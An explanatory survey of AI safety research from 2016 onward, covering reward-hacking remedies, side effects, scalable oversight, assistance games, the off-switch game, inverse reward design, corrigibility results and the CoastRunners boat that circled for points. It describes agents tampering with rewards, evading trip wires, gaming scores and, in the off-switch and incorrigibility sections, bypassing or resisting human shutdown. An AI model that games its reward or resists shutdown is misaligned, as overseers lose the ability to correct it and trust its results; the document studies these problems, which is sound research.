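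Other remedies aim to keep the agent from tampering with its reward. *Careful engineering* includes testing, formal verification and a sandbox that isolates the agent from the program that computes its reward. It will not catch every bug, but it might yield a small, highly reliable "core" agent that restrains the rest of the agent. *Adversarial blinding* trains the agent to have no information about certain variables, including those that reveal how its reward is generated. Amodei and colleagues mention no drawback, but an agent may need some of that information to do its job.

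*Reward pretraining* fixes the reward function before the agent starts to learn. The designer trains a model on examples of situations with their rewards, or infers a reward from demonstrations as in inverse reinforcement learning, and then freezes it. The agent can't influence the reward through its behaviour, because the reward no longer learns from anything. For the same reason nobody can correct the reward when the agent reaches situations that the examples did not cover, and Amodei and colleagues warn that this may create new vulnerabilities. (In experiments the following year, agents that trained on frozen learned rewards sometimes behaved bizarrely.)

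Two remedies change what the agent aims at. *Model lookahead* suits agents that plan with a model of the world. The designer can't influence an agent once it has overwritten its reward function, but can penalise it beforehand for planning to do so. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug once they took it but doesn't want to become an addict. The idea is close to Hibbard's reply to the delusion box. *Variable indifference* would make an agent optimise some variables and leave others alone, so that it pursues reward without trying to change the reward function or manipulate people. Nobody knew how to do this in general. The designer would also have to make sure the protected variables were the ones people care about and not imperfect readings of them.

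*Trip wires* are a way to detect reward hacking, but they don't prevent it. The designer plants a weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, monitors it, and stops any agent that exploits it. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it, and do harm in less obvious ways.

Most of the ten remedies protect the process that computes the reward. They help less when that process works as designed but the reward measures the wrong thing. If a robot earns points for using bleach, putting it in a sandbox or freezing its reward makes no difference. A person who looks at the office can help, and adversarial reward functions are the remedy that most directly requires one. The experiments suggested in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also focus mostly on protecting the reward process. The paper mainly proposes a realistic version of the delusion box, such as a physics simulation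 in which an agent could bend the light around it to distort what it sees.

### Side effects

Sorg's self-driving car, which used the shoulder of the road because nobody had penalised it for that, is an example of a *negative side effect*. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and the robot knocks over a vase of water in its path. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and no list of penalties will cover everything. An objective that rewards only moving the box implicitly gives everything else a value of zero, so the agent may do major damage for a tiny gain on its task.

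Side effects look much the same across very different tasks, since few jobs call for broken furniture. This suggested to Amodei and colleagues that a general solution might exist. The simplest one is a penalty for changing the environment:

reward = task reward − λ · d(sᵢ, s₀).

Here s₀ is the starting state, sᵢ is the present state, d measures the distance between them, and λ scales the penalty.

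Suppose d counts the objects that have moved, and three people each move a chair while the robot works. The robot loses 3λ for chairs it never touched. It could have avoided the loss by keeping the people out, and it can recover the points by putting the chairs back. A penalty on all change therefore gives the agent a reason to resist change from any source, including other people and ordinary events.

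A better version compares the future under the agent's policy with the future in which the agent does nothing. The chairs move in both futures, so they cancel out, while the broken vase appears in only one. But "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot that stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Designers could instead use a policy they know to be safe as the baseline, if they have one. The result also depends on how they describe the world. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the description includes the position of its blades, but not if it includes only that the fan is on.

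Another approach is to penalise an agent's influence, so that the robot avoids carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it doesn't plan to spill any. A possible starting point is *empowerment*, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and the states that may follow. This is roughly how many bits of information the agent could write into the world through its choices. Amodei and colleagues show why this measure fails as it stands. An agent that can choose whether to press a button that cuts off power to a million homes has at most one bit of empowerment from that choice. If someone is recording the agent's moves in a notebook, ten moves with four options each can produce 4¹⁰ different records, which is 20 bits, with hardly any effect on the world. Penalising empowerment might even lead an agent to break the vase now so that it no longer has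 the option of breaking it later.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests making the agent uncertain about its reward and learning the penalty for side effects from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. It acknowledges that side effects are a proxy for harm to others, which is what people object to, and that a side effect everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented.

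### Scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a system well when its true objective is impractical to check often. For the cleaning robot, that objective might be how satisfied its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designer uses quicker checks, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. Relying on these checks makes the other problems worse, because they can miss a broken vase or a hidden mess that a long inspection might reveal.

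Amodei and colleagues propose to study scalable oversight through *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, an idea they take largely from an informal essay by one of the six authors. The agent sees its reward only some of the time but is evaluated on the reward from every episode. In one version, the rewards it sees are selected at random. In another, which they consider more interesting, the agent chooses when to ask for its reward and must ask sparingly.

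Suppose an agent plays 1,000 episodes and sees the reward in 100 of them. Learning only from those 100 would be very slow. The paper describes several ways the agent could try to learn almost as fast as if it had seen every reward. It can train a model on the 100 episodes to predict the rewards in the other 900, giving less weight to uncertain predictions. It can ask for the reward at the moments that would teach it most, such as the frame in which an enemy ship explodes. Even without rewards, it can learn from the 900 episodes which states follow which actions, and use this to update its value estimates or build a model of its surroundings.

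The cleaning robot could discover a series of proxies in this way, each easier to check than the last. It might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. Amodei and colleagues think relying on such proxies could also encourage honesty. If the robot sweeps a mess under the rug, a person's pleased reaction no longer predicts the real reward, so the robot spoils a signal it relies on. This argument holds only if the detailed inspection would find the mess. Semi-supervised learning also doesn't address the obstacle Christiano raised in 2015, that some matters are too complex for a person to judge at all.

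"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests starting with a simple experiment in which an agent learns to balance a pole on a cart while seeing the reward in only a random 10% of episodes. It then suggests Atari games, where the agent should be able to learn to read the score on the screen after seeing only a few real rewards. A researcher could then test for reward hacking by letting the agent alter the displayed score without changing the real one. Amodei and colleagues also saw promise in hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and rewards sub-agents for carrying them out. They note that the sub-agents may not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as an agent may not serve its designer's.

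### Reception

The response to the paper was friendly. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) covered it within days, and Amodei told Baum that the press had treated it as practical engineering, without mentioning killer robots. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone, and a newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website called it "a very promising new AI safety research agenda". Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that the paper showed the kind of research Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund.

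Much of this praise came from people close to the authors. Krakovna had given detailed feedback on a draft, and Karnofsky disclosed that four of the six were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. Oren Etzioni's reaction is better evidence that the paper reached new readers, because he was an AI researcher who had publicly dismissed long-term worries about AI. Amodei quotes him as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei's explanation was that the doubters had mostly objected to vagueness and now had problems they could write papers about. Two years later, Sodhani still counted the paper among the most important pieces on AI safety.

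### Raji and Dobbe's critique

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe (2024) test the taxonomy against real failures. For three of the five problems, they examine what went wrong in a real case that seems to fit.

Two fatal car crashes, in which safety mechanisms existed but people did not use them, have been used to illustrate the problem of safe exploration. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber managers could review drivers' behavior, but US accident investigators found that they rarely did, and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck after failing to distinguish its white side from the sky. The driver could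 have overridden the system at any time but was relying on it too heavily to react.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a class action over the exposure of customers' private records. They argue that companies sometimes know about such harms and accept them because the company gets the benefits while others bear the harm. They also include harms from building a system, such as those to poorly paid workers who label disturbing material.

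For scalable oversight they turn to IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles. It then failed to adapt when regulators approved a new cancer drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. (The drug can't be why M. D. Anderson gave up on Watson, as Raji and Dobbe imply. They date the discovery to 2018, and the article they cite for the end of the project appeared in 2017.)

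They conclude that safety research focuses too much on what the developer controls, such as the reward function and training conditions, even though investigators mostly trace real accidents to organisations and users.

Raji and Dobbe's criticisms have reasonable replies. Amodei and colleagues said at the outset that accidents were one class of problem among several, and they listed privacy, fairness, security and economic effects as subjects for other work. Raji and Dobbe didn't examine reward hacking or distributional shift. The Watson case also supports the taxonomy, since the designers could not get the information they wanted, trained on a substitute, and got a system that fitted the substitute. The Uber crash required both an inattentive driver and a car that failed to recognise the pedestrian. If the car had recognised the pedestrian, it would not have needed an attentive driver.

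Two parts of the critique still hold after these replies. First, Amodei and colleagues define an accident by comparing what happened with what the designer intended, so harm that the designer foresaw and accepted doesn't count, however many people it affects. Second, they treat the scarcity of human attention as the obstacle to oversight. At Uber, managers neglected the means of oversight they already had, and reducing the number of evaluations needed would not have fixed that.

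Dobbe has since made the same criticism of the International AI Safety Report, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The economist Daron Acemoglu shows that the two views are compatible. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he blames cheating and flattery by current AI systems on training that relentlessly pursues imperfect measures such as user approval and benchmark scores. He also asks whose interests the systems are aligned with, since AI companies' leaders and workers have sharply different interests.

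### Ten years on

By 2026, the paper's problems were turning up in everyday products. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, mostly from 2025 and 2026. A language model sorted them into categories that can overlap. Destructive actions, the nearest match to negative side effects, account for 17.2% and reward hacking for 6.0%. Nobody has verified the reports, and users are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a gamed test, so the figures are weak evidence of which problem is more common.

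The harshest retrospective is Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes *Concrete Problems* as an early step in a shift towards pragmatic, empirical alignment research, and argues that this research sped up AI development. He discusses three of the paper's six authors. Amodei led the effort to scale up the language model GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. Christiano worked at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, and Schulman worked on WebGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Christiano has argued that human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT's success, but Ngo doubts this. Ngo says he isn't confident that the acceleration was bad for the world.

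This criticism is about what the authors and their colleagues did later, not about the taxonomy. It is relevant to the decision to favour problems that researchers could work on with existing systems, because solving them tends to make those systems more useful. Amodei and colleagues recognised this in 2016 and saw it as an advantage. They wrote that semi-supervised reinforcement learning would probably be useful "independent of its relevance to safety".

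## Treating the written reward as evidence, 2016 to 2017

In June 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested in passing that an agent might be uncertain about its own reward. The same month, a group at UC Berkeley built an approach on that uncertainty. The group included Stuart Russell, the roboticists Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student whom all three advised. They treated the reward function a designer writes, along with everything else people do, as evidence of what the designer wants. The agent's task is to increase the true reward while inferring it from that evidence.

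### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning, an existing method for inferring rewards from behaviour, to give a robot its goals. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the standard method assumes people act as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

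*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* is a game for two players, a human and a robot. It has states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for moving between states, a discount factor, and a reward function

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. At the start, chance picks θ from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. At every step both players see the state, act, and observe each other's action. They share the same reward, so the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it, although nobody has written either of these in as a goal. Researchers now call this broad family of models *assistance games*.

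In the paper's main example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. If she just performs the task, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expects this from everyone with θ below 0.5 learns only that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It acts on the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

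When both players use the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower limit, if she makes two staples and the robot makes 90, the result is worth 92 × 51/92 = 51, the same as if she makes one of each and the robot makes 50 of each. So a good teacher sometimes performs the task suboptimally, and a robot that assumes she performs it perfectly will misread her.

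Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a simulated grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A simulated human steered the robot for half the time, and the robot then acted alone on the reward it had inferred. The robot lost less reward after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that collected as much reward as possible. In one case the ordinary demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstration visited both good areas. The robot learned most when it modelled the human as good but imperfect. It learned nothing when it modelled the human's behaviour as random, and when it assumed perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

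The paper opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure of the purpose we put into a machine. It proposes giving machines no specific purpose and instead designing them to "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along."

### The off-switch game

A robot that pursues a fixed objective has a reason to stay switched on. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

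The robot in their game is considering an action worth U to the human, but it does not know U. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to U being +10 and 0.3 to U being −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits and the human judges correctly, she allows the action when U is +10 and switches the robot off when U is −10, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot serves the human best by letting her decide whether to switch it off, even though its plan is probably good by its own estimate.

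In general, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. Here Δ is 7 − 4 = 3. The advantage depends on the link between the human's choice and the value of the action. If lightning had an even chance of disabling a waiting robot, waiting would be worth only half of 4, and the robot would do better to act at once.

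People also make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e, or 7 − 10e. At e = 0.3 this equals 4, and waiting no longer has an advantage. The table repeats the calculation for robots with different degrees of confidence.

| Probability that the action is good | Best option without waiting | Waiting, human never errs | Waiting, human errs 10% of the time | Waiting, human errs 30% of the time |
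|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 6.9 |

If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, and the human errs with probability e, the advantage of waiting is 10(1 − p − e). With these payoffs, the robot should wait when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.1 by waiting for a human who never errs, and it should bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Bypassing the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

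They also derived a formula for a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, assuming that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′(U) measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices carry information, and the second is the loss it would expect if she overruled it at random. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) called the assumptions behind this calculation unrealistic and reworked the analysis with the human as a full player.

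The robot does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. A robot with no information about what people want can't choose a sensible plan to announce, and the loss grows with the number of plans available. The game leaves out other ways of learning about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

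### Inverse reward design

In the off-switch game, the agent treats a button press as evidence of what the human wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the same reasoning to the reward function itself, treating it as evidence of what the designer wants. It focused on the designer's limitations, whereas the optimal reward problem of 2010 had assumed a designer who knows the goal and an agent with limited abilities.

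In one example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on land with only dirt and grass, where it works well. The robot later comes across lava, which she never thought about. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

The method rests on one assumption, that designers tend to pick proxy rewards that lead to good behaviour, by the true reward, *in the training environment*. To express this mathematically, describe each route ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and let its reward be the weighted sum w · φ(ξ). Alice writes the proxy weights w̃, while the true weights are w*. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes that the robot takes in training when it follows w̃. The probability that Alice writes w̃ is then

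P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃).

The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards, and at β = 0 her choice carries no information. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probability of each possible true reward after the robot has seen the proxy:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β w* · φ̃) / Z(w*).

Z(w*) is the sum of exp(β w* · φ̃) over all the proxies Alice could have written, and the robot divides by it. Without this division, the robot would favour reward functions that give every route a high reward, because any proxy would score well under them.

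The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whichever proxy Alice writes. The true weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z, and her reward function gives the robot no information about that weight, even if she wrote a zero for lava. The robot does learn about dirt and grass, because different weights on those would have changed its routes in training.

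Computing Z exactly means solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, which is impractical. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a sample of proxies. The other treats the robot's training behaviour as β expert demonstrations and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

The robot also has to act on its uncertainty, and maximising the average reward would ignore it. Suppose a short route crosses one lava square and is worth 10 apart from the lava, and a detour is worth 8. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, the short route averages 10 and wins. In the worst case, however, it is worth 0 and the detour is still worth 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used *risk-averse planning*. The robot draws a set of possible weights from the posterior and chooses the route whose lowest reward is highest:

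ξ* = argmax over ξ of (min over w of w · φ(ξ)).

In preliminary tests, the robot did better when it took the minimum reward separately at each step. This is more cautious, and it requires only that some sampled weights rate lava badly, so no single sample has to capture the worst case for every kind of terrain. The worst case also depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which is usually arbitrary. The best reference point in these tests was the average features from training, which makes familiar routes the default.

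The main experiments took place in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot's route touched lava in four versions of the task.

| Version | What the robot could detect | Result of inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Each terrain directly, including lava | Avoided the lava |
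| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava | Mostly avoided squares that looked like a target to only one sensor |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with no lava indicator | Avoided lava nearly as well as in the first two versions |
| Classifier | The output of a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target | Did worse, as did the literal robot |

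The classifier version was hard because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot evaluated it. In the two-sensor version, a reward function relying on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the robot headed for a target on which both sensors agreed. This resembles the suggestion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to combine several measures, but here the robot itself identifies where the measures might disagree.

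These experiments show that the mechanism works, but they provide little evidence about real designers, because no people wrote reward functions for the tests. In the first two versions the researchers picked the proxy at random, and in the others they fixed it themselves. The method also requires the candidates to include something close to the true reward, and assumes that designers' errors are random rather than systematic. A risk-averse robot avoids unfamiliar good things too, such as a giant pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots to need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

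Later methods still avoid relying on a single written reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for example, trains agents against a set of possible proxy rewards, all sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

### Telling preferences from irrationality

With all these methods, many reward functions fit the same evidence. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change any decisions. Some disappears when the robot watches people in more environments, as it would have if Alice had tested her robot near lava. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified ambiguity that remains however much behavior the robot observes.

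Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, the process that turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A robot sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to work out both R and p. Suppose someone always takes the lift and never the stairs. They might like the lift and choose well, hate the lift and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and take the lift automatically. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every building, so more observation can't separate them. The problem extends to every possible reward function, because for each one there is some planner that produces the observed behaviour.

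The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Running p on R produces the policy π, so no explanation can be much simpler than π. But a short program can turn π into each of the absurd explanations, for example by building a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The absurd explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible.

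Reversing the signs of both the planner p and the reward R also leaves the behaviour unchanged. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R). The two explanations are almost equally simple, so a robot that prefers simple explanations has almost no reason to choose what a person wants over the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a realistic explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. For instance, it would have to include how much an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is disputable, because if people's real preferences and planning produce their behaviour, the shortest program for the behaviour may already contain both, which would make the true explanation simpler than the absurd ones. Even then, it would be hard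 to rule out the reversed explanation, which is longer than the true one by little more than two minus signs.

They call the missing assumptions *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about which rewards and which kinds of irrationality are plausible, and nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that we attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, not to predict what they will do. Better predictions therefore don't settle which preferences are the right ones.

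The Berkeley models make such assumptions explicitly. The off-switch game assumes the human is roughly rational. If she always chose wrongly, e would be 1, waiting would be worth 7 − 10 = −3, and her attempt to switch the robot off would be evidence that its plan was good. Armstrong and Mindermann saw "no reason for despair", since many assumptions are possible between people being nearly rational and nothing at all. Their result shows that a robot can't learn values purely by watching, but it doesn't establish how much a designer has to build in.

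### Wrong priors and private information

A robot can only be uncertain about possibilities that its designers included. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that errors in the prior or the reward function can remove a robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. In the off-switch game, if the programmers overlooked the possibility that the action is harmful, the robot takes p to be 1. Acting is then worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 − 10e, so any chance e of human error gives the robot a reason to bypass the human. If she presses the switch, the robot concludes that she made a mistake. The protection therefore fails when the programmers have made a serious error, which is when people most need an off switch. Carey preferred a design in which shutdown depends on one small, verified component instead of an entire prior.

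In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were more optimistic. They found that a robot obeys too little if its model of the human's preferences is missing features, while a robot whose model has irrelevant extra features obeys more and still does better than one that follows every order. They therefore recommended erring towards complex models. They also found that a robot with an adequate model should nearly always obey the first order it receives, so a robot inclined to refuse that order can infer that its model is missing something. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) described the disagreement as a debate over whether this conditional obedience was a feature or a bug.

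Later work has mostly made the conditions for obedience more explicit. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proved that an agent of this kind accepts shutdown under four conditions, including that the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows everything she has observed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies what happens when the human and the robot have different information. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), that paper shows that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown. A robot that knows something the human doesn't may expect her to make the wrong choice, however rational she is.

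Instead of relying on uncertainty, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent a small set of fixed utilities for accepting correction and tests them in a version of the off-switch game. Part of the problem then depends on the designer again, who has to write those utilities correctly.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects on more philosophical grounds that an assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assumes there is one. If some of a person's values can't be compared on a single scale, there is no true θ for the robot to find. This objection applies equally to an ordinary reward function, which also puts everything on one scale.

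### Solving assistance games, 2018 to 2026

The first obstacle to using these games was computation. The 2016 paper proved that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can be turned into a planning problem for a single coordinator, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. But at each step the coordinator has to choose a complete rule for what the human would do under every possible θ. With five actions and ten values of θ, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already knows θ. It also dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. In the larger games that could then be solved, the human taught the robot without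 being programmed to do so.

Even so, Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that he saw assistance games mainly as an analytical tool. He did not think that building them directly into current systems would meaningfully reduce existential risk, because methods for tracking uncertainty about objectives were too weak for systems capable enough to be a threat.

The largest practical advance since then came from Berkeley in 2025. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with around ten or fewer in earlier experiments. With a standard learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost reward. AssistanceZero separates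 guessing the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next move, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan.

Working with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it treated the correction as evidence about the whole wall and removed the other extra blocks.

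The assistant still depended on a good model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models of near-optimal builders predicted real players badly, so they chose a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. That is a workable answer to Armstrong and Mindermann in a game where everyone knows the goal is to copy the blueprint, but it is harder to see an equivalent for someone's wider preferences.

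Most AI assistants learn from people's ratings or comparisons of their answers. Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing this with assistance games in which the players' actions are chat messages. An assistant unsure of what its user wants would then have a reason to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops this idea for agents based on language models. Its agents plan with a model of the user that differs from the simulated user in the test, which makes the test more realistic.

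*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes general planning in assistance games as still too slow for a robot to do while it is running, and gives an exact solution for cases in which one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) produced the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, even when the human's preferences change from round to round. In the long run, the two players earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, provided the human also follows an algorithm of her own. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

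## The boat race, corrupted rewards and the first test environments, 2016 to 2017

In late 2016, most arguments about reward hacking were still about imaginary machines, such as the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Over the next year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind produced a demonstration, a mathematical model and a set of test environments.

### CoastRunners

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, an OpenAI blog post of 21 December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training a reinforcement learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they used it as the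 reward and put the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

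This is the bicycle of 1998 again, circling its starting point to collect reward. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had popularised the term "reward hacking" six months earlier, and the boat gave it an example that anyone could grasp in a few seconds. It is also an unusually clean example, because the agent broke no rule of the game and tampered with nothing. Later papers cite it constantly. It even has an entry in a catalogue of AI failures, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, which lists OpenAI as both the developer and the injured party. (A machine-generated label there dates the harm to after deployment, which is a stretch for a benchmark run.)

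The boat race shows less than its fame suggests, because OpenAI used the game's existing score instead of writing a reward function for racing. The game's makers had designed that score for people, who usually already want to race. The result is therefore good evidence about borrowing a convenient measure, but only weak evidence about careful reward design. A reward for distance along the course might have worked, but in their post Clark and Amodei report no attempt to fix the reward, and they don't mention how many other games in the benchmark had scores that worked well. In their defence, designers often borrow convenient measures, and Clark and Amodei themselves acknowledged that it is often infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do.

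Clark and Amodei proposed three remedies. An agent could learn from demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race. People could rate the agent's attempts, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, in which finishing matters. They warned that an agent trained this way, on games where driving off the road carries a small penalty, might apply the same small penalty where it is dangerous. A neural network that extrapolated the reward might also give high values to strange situations that nobody wants.

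### A model of corrupted rewards

All three remedies give the agent information that the score doesn't contain. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues at the Australian National University and DeepMind worked out when such information is enough. One of them, Laurent Orseau, had helped devise the delusion box.

Their model adds a second reward to the standard one. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which expresses what the designer wants. The agent sees only the observed reward

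R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where C is the *corruption function*. In most states C_s changes nothing. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in the shower C_s turns every true reward into 1. The boat's lagoon has the same form, with a high observed reward and a true reward of 0. The model covers both reward gaming and reward tampering, because all that matters is where the two numbers differ.

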